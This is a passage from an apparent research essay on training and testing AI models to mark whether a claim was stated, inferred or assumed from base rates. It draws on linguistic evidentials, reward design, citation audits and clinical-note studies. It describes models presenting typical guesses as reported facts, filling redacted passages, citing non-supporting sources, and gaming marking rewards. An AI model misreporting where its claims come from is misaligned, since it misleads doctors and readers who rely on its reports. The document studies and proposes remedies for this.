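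The summary keeps the stated confidence exactly, so a check of confidence alone would find nothing wrong. But it leaves out what the 80% is based on, and neither the doctor nor another model can recover that from the text. They could still find out if the system kept the first version or a link to it, but not if the system deleted that version.

The stored memory then omits the number, which was the last sign that the claim was a guess. A careful model could put "probably" back, but it could not work out why the claim was only probable. The later answer misleadingly attributes the claim to the man's records. The records do now contain it, but a doctor would reasonably take this to mean that somebody had asked him.

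## Teaching models to mark where a claim comes from

A Turkish speaker who says that Ahmet saw Ali has to choose between two past-tense endings. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* normally means the speaker witnessed it. *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* means the speaker heard about it or worked it out, and an English translation needs an extra word such as "apparently" or "reportedly". A model that shortens the English can drop that word and still leave a complete sentence, whereas dropping the Turkish ending would also remove the past tense.

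Turkish and some other languages have evidentials, such as verb endings that show how the speaker knows something. English has no such endings, but developers could train assistants to add marks that do the same job. Languages with evidentials offer some guidance on which marks to use.

### How many marks a language needs

In *Evidentials*, Aikhenvald (2015) draws on about 700 languages and lists six kinds of source that their grammars repeatedly mark. Five match the Tariana forms: what the speaker saw, sensed, inferred, assumed or was told. The sixth is for reports that name the person who spoke. Most systems merge several of these. Hinuq, a language of Daghestan, has two past-tense forms. One speaker used the first to say that his father, whom he knew, lived to be 80, and the second to say that a man he had never known lived to be 120. The second form covers inference, assumption and hearsay,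 so listeners can't tell from the verb which one the speaker relied on.

The Turkish ending in *görmüş* is similarly limited, because it doesn't separate inference from hearsay. An assistant with only two marks, "in the recording" and "not in the recording", would have the same problem, because it would give "He works nights" and "He smokes" the same mark. Some languages avoid this with separate forms for direct, inferred, assumed and reported information.

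A single sentence may also need two marks. In Jarawara, a language spoken in Brazil, a man described seeing a place that other people had told him was an old camp. He put an eyewitness ending on the verb and a reported one on the words for the camp. The "15 pack-year smoking history" in the stomach patient's note would also need two marks, because the patient gave the number of years but the model assumed a pack a day.

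### A Turkish experiment with people and models

In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) tested whether the choice of ending depends on how much the speaker trusts the source. They asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's text message, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". Both sentences report second-hand news, so the textbook rule predicts the *görmüş* type of ending in both.

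Of the answers that used either ending, 67.7% had the *gördü* type when the source was trustworthy and 51.8% when it was not. So Turkish speakers were partly marking how much they believed the claim. Aikhenvald distinguishes evidentials from markers of reliability in principle, but she also describes languages whose evidentials have come to express degrees of certainty.

A model trained to imitate ordinary usage might also mix up a claim's source with its reliability. It could learn to use "stated" to mean "stated by someone reliable", and might then leave the mark off when a patient says he takes his tablets every day. The doctor needs to know that he said so even if she doubts him.

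Karakaş and Şimşek then gave 200 sentences to ten language models in three formats. The models completed each sentence freely, completed it after being told to use the past tense, or chose between two finished words. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people and three of the models used the *gördü* type for trusted sources than for untrusted ones.

| | Free completion | Told to use the past tense | Choice of two words |
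|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish speakers | 15.9 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.6 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, adapted for Turkish | 6.9 | 2.2 | 16.0 |
| Orbita | −14.0 | 18.1 | 7.0 |

Gemma-3-27B's choices shifted in the same direction as people's each time. Orbita's shifted the opposite way in the first format. Most of the other models showed little effect, and some nearly always gave the same ending. Novus, for instance, chose the *gördü* type for 99% of trusted sources and 98% of untrusted ones.

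Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that models don't reliably share the human sensitivity to sources, but one of their measures exaggerates the gap. In the two-word test, they counted *gördü* as correct for trusted sources and *görmüş* for untrusted ones, and most models scored between 50% and 58% (guessing would give 50%). The human answers would score only about 58% by that rule, because people often used the "wrong" ending too. The models' results also changed from one format to the next, which is better evidence of a weakness. However, the ten models were mostly small or adapted for Turkish, and none was a leading assistant.

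### "May", "must" and "know"

Models can also have trouble with English words for certainty. For *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) wrote 150 short stories in which the evidence either settles a question or leaves it open. In one type, someone hides a toy in a red, green or blue box. If the story rules out the red and green boxes, the toy *must* be in the blue one. If the story rules out only the red box, the toy *may* be in the blue one.

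The eight open models, all from 2024, chose the right word between 51.2% and 95.3% of the time. A model that always answered "must" would be right half the time, so Li and colleagues also counted how often a model got both versions of a story right. Qwen2-7B did so for only 2.4% of pairs, while Qwen2.5-72B did so for 90.7%. In an earlier study of the same kind of task, adults were right 97–100% of the time.

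The models did better when the answer was "must" than when it was "may", so they were more likely to overstate an open question than to understate a settled one. The error in "He smokes" is also an overstatement.

A second test used stories in which one character moves an object while another is away. The models had to choose "know", "believe" or "doubt" for statements about where the object was and where each character thought it was. Accuracy ranged from 36.4% to 72.8%, and no model got all eight statements right for more than 5.6% of the stories. Every model did better on facts than on the characters' beliefs. Newer models may do much better on both tests, but the paired scoring would still be useful because it exposes a model that uses one word for everything.

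### Whether models respond to marks

Marks are also meant for the models that later summarise or retrieve a text. Kwon's memory experiments suggested that "reportedly" has little effect on these models. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured the effect of such wording across 15 model set-ups. Each model estimated the probability of a claim before and after reading one new sentence, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". For example, the claim might be that it rained, based on wet ground and open umbrellas, and the new sentence might mention a water festival nearby, which makes rain less likely.

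In 13 of the 15 set-ups, the estimate moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less, on a 100-point scale, when the news was hearsay. The whole movement was 16.1 to 28.9 points, so most models discounted hearsay, but modestly. Some of the reduction came from estimates that moved the wrong way, which is not how a careful reader would treat a rumour. Jhang does not say how large the discount should be, because nobody had measured how far people's estimates would move.

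Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, show that a model can identify the better source and still ignore it. In their invented scenarios, two sources disagree and one has a better record of accuracy. The researchers asked 13 models which source had the better record and, separately, which account they supported. They then swapped the records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

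GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source and always switched sides after the swap. Qwen3.8-27B identified it 99.5% of the time, but its choices did not change. Claude Opus 4.7 identified it 98.8% of the time, and its choices changed by 33 percentage points.

When Zhang and colleagues added a principle for weighing sources to a structured record of the evidence, the effect of the swap rose by 39.2 and 47.2 points in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, but a smaller Qwen model showed no comparable change. The principle did not make the models worse at questions that a trusted record had already settled. Developers who add marks to a text may therefore also have to tell or train later models how to use them.

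### Why ordinary training discourages marks

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions about patients, and a grader awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. One question is whether a man with lung disease smokes. Nobody asked him, but 80% of patients like him smoke, so the answer "He smokes" earns 0.8 points on average. "Not stated" earns nothing, and neither does the more informative "Most patients with this disease smoke; nobody asked him", because it doesn't say whether he smokes.

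Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in a 2025 paper. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but it may still score that lower than a passable answer containing a hallucination.

Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive affects more than the benchmark. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

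The remedy would not have caught "He smokes" anyway. A model guessing a birthday will often give two different dates, but one relying on a strong base rate will probably output "smokes" both times.

Penalties for wrong answers don't solve the problem either. Suppose a correct claim earns 1 point and an error loses 9. If 80% of patients with a disease smoke, "He smokes" earns 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 point on average, so the model should leave the claim out. But if 95% smoke, the claim earns 0.95 − (0.05 × 9) = 0.5 points. For any penalty, a high enough base rate gives the claim a positive average score. The penalty depends on how often the claim is false, but the problem is that the model states it when nobody reported it.

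### Training models to express confidence

Several training methods reward a model for showing how sure it is. A common one asks for an answer and a confidence level, then reduces the reward by the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) used a reward of this kind.

If the model says "He smokes" with 100% confidence, it earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If it gives its confidence as 80%, it earns

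0.8 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.64

and no other figure would earn more. The method therefore teaches the model to write "He smokes (80%)". That is an improvement on the flat statement, but it is also the sentence that raised the doctor's estimate to 94% because she took the figure for evidence about this patient. The model would earn exactly the same for a mumbled answer on the recording that it had an 80% chance of hearing correctly.

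*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) extends the idea to whole passages by rewarding a model for text that helps readers make well-calibrated forecasts. Collecting enough human forecasts for training would be expensive, so the researchers used cheaper substitutes for training and human readers for the evaluation. Readers' forecasts became better calibrated, and the text was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, text from strong models trained for factual accuracy.

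The improvement carried over to scientific questions and, without further training, to biographies. Biographies are full of gaps that a model can fill with what is usual for people of the same profession or period. A calibrated model might write that a scientist "probably" taught at a university. Readers would know how far to trust the claim, but not whether it came from a record of her career or from what scientists usually do.

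These methods also require the right answer, at least during training. If nobody asked the patient about tobacco, a trainer would have to find out some other way whether he smokes before she could score the model's confidence.

### Training models to name a source

Khalifa and colleagues (2024) proposed source-aware training, which attaches an identifier to each training document. The model first learns to associate each identifier with the document's contents, then learns to cite the identifier when answering a question. Such a citation could show where the model learned that most patients with a disease smoke, but it would not show that anyone had said this patient smokes. A reader might still mistake it for evidence about him.

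*FactAppeal* (2025) presents a scheme for labelling factual claims in news articles by whether and how they appeal to a source. Annotators mark the source, its credentials, the person it spoke to and the time, if the article gives them. If the article gives only "sources say", they leave the type of source blank. The researchers also trained models on the task, and the longest run took four hours on a single graphics processor.

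A similar model could find every unattributed claim in a clinical note. But it would treat "He sleeps badly" and "He smokes" alike, because neither sentence gives a source and only the recording shows which one was reported. Labels for training an assistant therefore have to come from comparing the text with its source.

None of these methods trains a model to distinguish sourced, inferred and typical claims, and no well-known experiment has trained and tested all three marks together. The nearest evidence comes from MirageBench, where models made far fewer unwarranted claims when the prompt required them to label each item "directly stated" or "inferred", though they were also doing a different task. Cleaning the training reports, as researchers did with X-ray reports, removes one kind of unsupported claim but doesn't teach a model to mark the rest.

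### A reward that does not depend on the truth

One advantage of rewarding marks rather than confidence is that a grader could check the marks without knowing whether the claims are true. For example, she would need only the recording and the note to check whether the recording states that a patient smokes.

Suppose that the note has to cover a fixed list of items, such as sleep, work and smoking. For each item the model writes a flat statement, a marked inference ("judging by the appointment he asked for, he works nights") or a marked generalisation ("most patients with this disease smoke; nobody asked him"). A flat statement counts as a claim that the source states the matter, since that is how doctors read it. Most of the note can therefore stay as short as it is now. The points might look like this:

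| What the recording contains | Flat statement | Marked as inferred | Marked as typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A detail that supports it | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing about it | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The model now loses 2 points for saying "He smokes", whether or not the man smokes, and earns 1 point for the honest version. Under the ordinary grader, "He smokes" earned 0.8 points and the honest version earned 0. The order of the scores matters more than their exact values, and a hospital could raise the penalties for items such as allergies.

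The list of items has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise a model could collect points by adding dozens of easy claims, or avoid penalties by leaving out all the difficult ones.

Trainers could also build examples whose correct marks they already know. They would start with a conversation in which the patient says that he smokes, then make two copies, replacing his statement in the first with a hint, such as a question about where visitors can buy cigarettes, and deleting it in the second. The claim that he smokes would stay the same, but its correct mark would change from sourced in the original to inferred in the first copy and typical in the second. Someone would have to check that no other line states or suggests that he smokes. If the model scored only when it marked all three versions correctly, as in Li and colleagues' paired scoring, it could not succeed by always using the same mark.

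### Labelling everything "inferred"

A badly designed reward would teach a model to mark every claim as inferred. The label sounds modest and is hard to disprove, and if the grader penalised only false attributions to a source, a model that used the label everywhere would never lose a point. Its notes would be useless because the doctor could no longer tell which statements came from the patient.

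The points in the table discourage this. Suppose a note covers ten items. Seven are stated in the recording, two are supported by a detail in it, and one is not mentioned. Marking all ten correctly earns 10 points. Marking everything as inferred earns 0 for the first seven, 2 for the next two and −1 for the last, a total of 1. Stating everything flatly also earns 1, because the seven sourced statements earn 7 points and the other three lose 6.

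The reward still depends on a grader who can tell an inference from a generalisation. The permissive judge from the dispute over clinical notes might accept "He smokes" as a reasonable inference from the disease. A model trained with that judge would learn to write "judging by his diagnosis, he smokes", which presents the base rate as a finding about this patient. The grader would have to require evidence of smoking other than the disease itself. Some cases will still be borderline, and a trainer could leave them out instead of rewarding the model for copying one grader's opinion.

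Models may also learn to add marks that don't tell the reader what a claim rests on. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by four language models with 150 by human writers. He separated marks that tie a claim to evidence from what he calls performed hesitancy, such as remarks about how complex a question is. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the models' essays as in the human ones. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human writers had no such instruction. But rewarding cautious wording could have the same effect. A grader should therefore give no credit for "it seems" or "this is a complex picture" unless the sentence also says what the claim rests on.

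### General knowledge without a source

The sentence "Most patients with this disease smoke" is itself a claim, and the recording can't support it. The model learned it in training from an unknown number of documents and usually can't identify them. If every claim needed a supporting passage, the model would have to leave out the base rate or invent a reference for it.

Some languages have a grammatical form for statements based on common knowledge. Aikhenvald describes a "general knowledge" evidential in the Nambikwara languages of Brazil, which speakers use for what everybody in the community knows. In Tariana, speakers prefer the "assumed" form when they expect the listener to share the knowledge. Neither form names a source, but the listener learns that the speaker is relying on shared knowledge and has no special information about the case.

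The phrase "as is usual with this disease" could work in the same way, and a grader could check it in two steps. She would use the recording to check that nobody discussed the matter, and a reference work to check that the pattern is real. The second step requires knowing whether the claim is true, but a published rate for a whole group is much easier to find than one man's smoking habits. A model that gives a figure should meet a higher standard than one that writes "most", because "80%" implies that somebody counted.

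### Marks invented after the fact

A model may write "He works nights" because patients with his symptoms often do, then cite the early appointment as support even though it played no part in producing the sentence. A grader who sees only the recording and the note can't detect this.

How the model arrived at the sentence may not matter to the doctor. The mark is correct if the appointment really does point to night work, and she can weigh that detail herself. The danger is that a model trained to cite a detail will cite one that isn't evidence for the claim. "He smokes, judging by his cough" sounds like an inference, but if non-smokers with the disease cough just as much, the cough makes him no more likely to be a smoker than any other patient with the disease.

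A justification invented afterwards is a more serious problem for a developer who wants to know why a model makes a claim. What a model writes about its evidence can differ from the information it contains. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) assembled 45,134 medical claims from six public sources and reports that the strength of the evidence could be read from a model's internal activity but not from the grades the model stated. This finding concerns the strength of evidence, not whether a patient said something, but it suggests that better marks might sometimes require a model to report information it already has.

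One precaution is to have the model list the relevant passages for each item, mark the items that have none, and only then write the note from that list. This makes it harder for the model to attach a passage to a guess it has already made, though it could still choose passages to suit a conclusion it was likely to reach anyway.

### What developers ask of their models

According to Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the company's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it leaves out how much worse a wrong answer is. The ranking also doesn't depend on where the answer came from. If the patient does smoke, "He smokes" counts as correct and outranks "not stated".

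Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks for calibrated confidence. It also tells the models not to create false impressions, including through technically true statements or misleading implications. The second rule applies more directly to the fault in the clinical note. Even if the man smokes, writing "He smokes" in his medical history implies that he reported it or that his records show it. But to follow the rule, the model has to work out what a doctor will infer from a sentence, and that is harder for a trainer to score than whether a note matches a recording.

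For records of what people said or did, a developer could add a narrower rule that ranks a statement that the source doesn't contain the information above a guess, even a correct one. The rule would not suit every task. Someone who asks what is probably wrong with a car wants the assistant's best guess and will usually know that it is a guess.

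## Testing and checking the marks in use

A developer who has trained a model to mark its claims still has to check whether the marks are right, which accuracy scores don't measure. Suppose a tester compares the 100 claims in an assistant's notes with the recordings and counts 60 sourced, 25 inferred and 15 typical. The assistant states 80 of the claims flatly, so readers will take those 80 as sourced.

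| Actual kind | Stated flatly | Marked as inferred | Marked as typical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced | 58 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Inferred | 12 | 13 | 0 | 25 |
| Typical | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

If all the sourced claims, 90% of the inferred ones and 80% of the typical ones are true, 76.8 of the 80 flat statements (96%) are true. But 22 of the 80 aren't in the recordings, so the assistant misreports where 27.5% of its flat statements come from. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements would find about three errors and pass the other 19 guesses. If the assistant became better at guessing, its accuracy could rise to 100% while the share of statements with a misreported source stayed at 27.5%.

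The tester therefore needs other measures. The table below uses four of them to compare this assistant with two crude alternatives, one that states everything flatly and one that marks everything as inferred.

| Measure | This assistant | All flat | All "inferred" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statements that the source doesn't contain | 22/80 = 27.5% | 40/100 = 40% | No flat statements |
| Typical claims stated flatly | 10/15 = 67% | 100% | 0% |
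| Sourced claims marked as something else | 2/60 = 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Share marked correctly, averaged over the three kinds | 61% | 33% | 33% |

The top row matters most to readers because it shows how far they can trust a flat statement as a report. Assistants that mark too many claims do worse on the third row. The last row is the average of the shares of correct marks within each kind of claim (58/60, 13/25 and 5/15), so an assistant that uses one mark for everything can't score above 33%. With a simple count of correct marks, an assistant that states every claim flatly would score 60%, because most claims in a note are sourced.

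Excessive marking is a risk. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to report any hints in the questions they answered. They reported every hint when there was one, but they also reported hints in 150 of the 220 trials that contained none (68.2%). They would have had a perfect score if every question had contained a hint.

### Withholding a detail

Someone has to sort the claims to fill in such a table, and if a model does the sorting, its results can differ severalfold depending on its instructions. Testers can avoid most disputes over sorting by deleting a detail from the source and checking whether the model being tested supplies it anyway. Any value it gives is a guess, even if it is correct.

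A hospital in San Francisco ran a test like this by accident. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits. The hospital had redacted parts of the notes to protect patients' identities, and the prompt told GPT-4 to add nothing that was not in them. Reviewers found hallucinations in 42 of the summaries. In 15 of the 48 hallucinations they described, the most common kind, GPT-4 had filled in a redacted passage. It filled one with "headache". In another, it wrote that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was a migraine. A senior doctor rated that error's potential harm 6 out of 7.

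Many of the other hallucinations were typical claims about what doctors tell patients at discharge. GPT-4 invented specialist follow-up 11 times and advice about when to return to the emergency department seven times. Williams and colleagues observe that such instructions were often appropriate, as if they came from a standard set for the diagnosis. These counts are out of date because the model is from 2023. A model may also be more likely to fill in redacted text than details a patient never mentioned.

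Newer tests withhold information on purpose. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested two models with reference material that covered only part of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 140 of 196 uncovered parts (71%), and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so on 161 of 178 (90%). Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%. With that instruction, Llama also withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover, which the researchers could detect only because the test included covered parts.

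GPT-4 had a similar instruction in the emergency study and still filled in missing details, so a developer can't assume that one sentence in the prompt will be enough. The answer format may also matter, as the template that required an entry for drug allergies suggested. *PhantomFill* (2026) describes a way to measure this, in which a model receives the same document and question three times. It answers once in prose, once in a form where every field accepts "insufficient evidence" or a blank, and once in a form that requires an answer and a quotation. Only the format changes, so any difference in invented answers must come from it. Some documents do contain the answer, which makes it possible to detect a model that always chooses "insufficient evidence".

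For clinical notes, a tester could reuse the edited conversations suggested for training, in which the patient's remark about smoking has been removed, and count how often the assistant still states whether he smokes.

### Cases that break the pattern

A model that doesn't fill gaps in a source may still replace what the source reports with what is typical. Researchers test for this with atypical cases, in which the source and the base rate support different answers, such as a patient with the lung disease who says he has never smoked. In the emergency study, GPT-4 failed such a case by describing a patient as a former smoker when he was a former drinker who had never smoked.

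*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) applies the idea to medical images that show rare anatomy. GPT-5 answered 80% of questions correctly when the anatomy was typical and 44% when it was atypical. The researchers then told the model that the image was likely to show atypical anatomy and named an atypical answer. Accuracy on atypical images rose to 95%, but the named answer was correct for those images, so GPT-5 could have answered correctly without looking at them. On typical images the named answer was wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 42%. In both conditions GPT-5 seems to have relied heavily on the expectation it started with.

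Attempts to fix the problem can involve the same trade-off, because a method that improves answers about unusual images can spoil answers about ordinary ones. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) therefore uses 300 matched pairs of images, each with one ordinary image and one that contradicts common sense. If only the atypical images were scored, a model could do well merely by learning to give unusual answers.

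Testers can also make atypical cases by editing the source. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) changed one or two cells in real tables, such as a country's population, so that the tables contradicted what models had learned. It sorted the answers into those that matched the altered table, those that matched the real-world figure, and other errors. This separates models that fall back on what they had learned from models that misread the table. Since the correct answer is false in the real world, the test measures faithfulness to the source rather than factual accuracy.

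*Seeing is Believing* (2026) argues for testing models with rare but real cases rather than physically impossible ones, because a model that fails on an impossible image may just be bad at reasoning about impossible things. The paper also found that models agreed less than 80% of the time about what to expect, so a case that surprises one model may not surprise another. A tester should therefore ask each model what it expects before showing it the source. The models in MirageBench guessed less about people who defied stereotypes, so a test full of striking exceptions may make a model look more careful than it is with ordinary patients.

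### Links from claims to passages

Tests cover only a sample of cases, so readers still have to judge individual claims. Many assistants help by linking claims to sources. The most widely seen example is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Two audits in 2026 checked whether the linked pages support the claims in these summaries.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews in March and April by searching for trending topics. A language model split them into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages its overview cited. It found no adequate support for 11.0% of the claims. About 4.1% of all claims conflicted with a cited page or had sources that disagreed, and 7.0% appeared in none of the text the researchers could retrieve. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket-selling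 site, but its sources named only other sellers.

The 11.0% leaves out some claims that present what is typical as if it had been reported. Xu and colleagues counted another 4.4% of claims as supported although the sources backed them only in less specific terms. Their example is an overview that described the 2026 Oscars as "scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m." None of the sources gave an end time for that year. One gave 10:30 for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the ceremony's usual length. The overview presented the usual end time as the scheduled one. If all the claims in this group were like that one, the share of claims with a misleading source would be 15.4%.

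The results for health questions were much worse. In September, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from a medical benchmark (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake. None of its cited pages contained that advice, which is familiar enough that a model could have supplied it from general knowledge.

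The two audits' results differ partly because the medical questions were longer and harder. The methods also differed. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that an overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against its own citations. Their checking program was also stricter than human checkers, so they raised their estimate from 47.1%.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by doctors and found no relationship between how accurate an overview was and how well its sources supported it (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews with and without citations scored about the same. One possible reason is that Google's model writes from what it learned in training and adds sources afterwards, though the audit can't establish this. Similarly, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro cited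 sources least often of the chatbots tested but came third in accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 came second for citations and fifth for accuracy, at 85.0%.

Assistants that write long research reports also misattribute claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark in which the cited pages supported 78% to 94% of claims, depending on the system. On a harder 2026 benchmark drawn from real use, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

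A linked claim still needs a label, because a textbook page linked to "He smokes" would support only a claim about how common smoking is. An inferred claim should link to the detail in the recording that it was based on, such as the request for an early appointment, and the sentence should still say that the claim is an inference.

### Whether the passage yields the answer

A reader who follows a link also needs it to lead to the right passage. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked models to list the sentences behind their answers to questions about long documents. They then gave a model only those sentences and repeated the question. If the answer changed, the sentences were not enough to produce the original answer.

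Lin and colleagues conclude that roughly half of the provenance the models generated was not verifiable in this sense. Their averages are a little better than that. The sentences failed to reproduce the answer 26% of the time for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash, all of which are old models.

They propose to search for the passage instead of asking the model to name it. Let T be the full text, Q the question and L the model. A selection of sentences P counts as verifiable provenance if

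L(P, Q) ≈ L(T, Q)

where ≈ means that the two answers are the same or equivalent. The whole text always passes, so the method looks for a selection from which nobody can remove a single sentence without changing the answer. Deleting sentences one at a time from the full text would take over two hours for a typical document in one of their collections. Their program, BLIP, first divides the text into about 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance. It adds blocks until the answer reappears, or discards the less relevant half if that is quicker, and only then removes individual sentences. This costs about as much as asking the original question.

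In one use, journalists want to extract officers' names from police records on the use of force. A single case file can run to 35 pages, and a reporter can check a name much faster when shown the few sentences it came from.

The guarantee covers only what the model does with the passage. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model asked when a paper was published. The model can find the right year in the paper's reference list, in an entry for a different paper. That passage contains the right year but gives a person no reason to believe the answer.

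Typical claims create a similar problem. Suppose the man with the lung disease did say that he smokes. If the model would answer "yes" from his diagnosis alone, BLIP could delete his statement, find that the answer stays the same, and return the diagnosis as the provenance. A sourced claim would then look typical. But the same behaviour could help a tester find guesses. If nobody mentioned smoking and the model still answers "yes" when given only the diagnosis, it is probably relying on the base rate. To tell the two cases apart, the tester could replace the patient's statement with "I have never smoked" and see whether the answer changes.

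### Second models and stored records

A second model can check claims against the source before a person reads them. Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts from the checker that Xu and colleagues used, and the other two were too lenient. But a checker can examine only the claims it receives. In a sample of 100 overviews, the model that split the text into claims missed 273 facts, about one in six, and 62 of the overviews had at least one missing. A guess in a subordinate clause could go unchecked in this way.

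The checker should be a different model from the writer, since models in MirageBench varied widely in how strictly they judged their own claims. It should also sort each claim into one of the three kinds, because a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" would not show that the writer had inferred "He works nights".

Once an assistant stores a claim, a later checker may no longer have the recording. A provenance record solves this by storing a link to the source with the claim. In the profiling system that Khan and colleagues built, each stored attribute comes with a confidence score, the posts it rests on, a short explanation and one of four labels: grounded, weak, implicit or none. The model assigns the label, so the label also needs checking, which someone can do by reading the cited posts. When the researchers gave a model only the cited posts of real Reddit users, it recovered the correct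 age or sex 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts.

The links also make corrections easier, because when a user deletes or corrects a post, the system can find the conclusions that depended on it and work them out again. Without links, "He smokes" would stay in the profile after the user deleted the post it was based on.

When several models work on a text in turn, a record of each step can show which one lost the source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) does this for research assistants that combine several models. Its labels distinguish a sentence that earlier text doesn't support from one that had a citation until a later model dropped it. In the second case, a developer can restore the citation from the earlier text, but in the first there is none to restore.

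### What clinicians change in drafts

The doctor who signs a clinical note is the final check on it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI drafts from two commercial scribes with the final versions of 62,811 note sections at University of California Health. In 4,803 sections, clinicians replaced wording that had no hedge with wording that had at least one, and in 3,135 they did the reverse. The most common single swap, from "likely" to "possibly", occurred 71 times.

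This fits the evidence that models make text sound more certain, but it doesn't establish that the drafts were overconfident. Clinicians' replacements were longer than the original wording, averaging 5.45 words per section against 3.8, and longer text has more room for hedges. The proportion of words that were hedges hardly changed, from about 2.9% before editing to 3.0% afterwards, based on the published totals. The word list also included "or" and "if", and the second most frequent swap was from "or" to "if", a change that may have nothing to do with doubt.

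The main comparison left out sentences that clinicians deleted or added outright, although the added sentences contained 77,981 hedges, far more than the replacements. Zhou and colleagues also did not adjust for differences between specialties or patients. Some hedges may protect the doctor rather than inform the reader, since clinicians in an earlier study described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection.

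Nobody compared the notes with the recordings, which is the largest gap in the evidence on typical details stated as if they had been reported. A doctor who changes "pneumonia" to "likely pneumonia" adjusts a confidence mark and may be expressing her own judgement of the case. Her edits can't show how many invented details she left in because they looked plausible.

### Whether readers use source labels

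Outside medicine, chatbot answers contain many phrases that sound like evidential marks but few sources that readers can open. Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. Among answers that made a checkable claim and received a relevant reply, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, and 1.33% contained a web address. Some of the original links may be missing from the saved conversations.

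Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. They did each more often when the answer mentioned an authority or expressed uncertainty, so they did not simply accept such wording. But Biswas and Lin could see only what people typed next. They don't know who opened a link or searched elsewhere, or whether the challenges were justified.

An experiment with 81 readers shows how much a clear, correct label can help. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked the readers to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were accurate, and the researchers had invented others in the same polished style.

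| What readers saw beside the text | Fabricated text | Accurate text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| A "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| A panel showing how many claims had been verified | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Without a label, readers could not tell the two apart. The panel, with entries such as "5/5" claims verified, separated them by more than four points. The researchers set the panel by hand so that it was always correct, and describe the result as an upper bound. An automatic version, tested on 200 answers, was barely better than chance at picking out hallucinations. Counting sources can make a false claim look well supported, because many web pages repeat popular misconceptions.

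Readers may also trust a label that is wrong. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), people looked at faces labelled as human or AI-generated. When a label was false, their responses followed the label more than the actual origin, which they could not detect from the face. Similarly, a doctor who reads "the patient said he smokes" in a colleague's note cannot tell whether the patient said it unless she can open the recording. Some people do doubt labels. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) suspected that polished comments labelled as human were written by AI, and that AI-labelled comments with typos were written by a human. But they were relying on style, which is weak evidence of where a claim came from.

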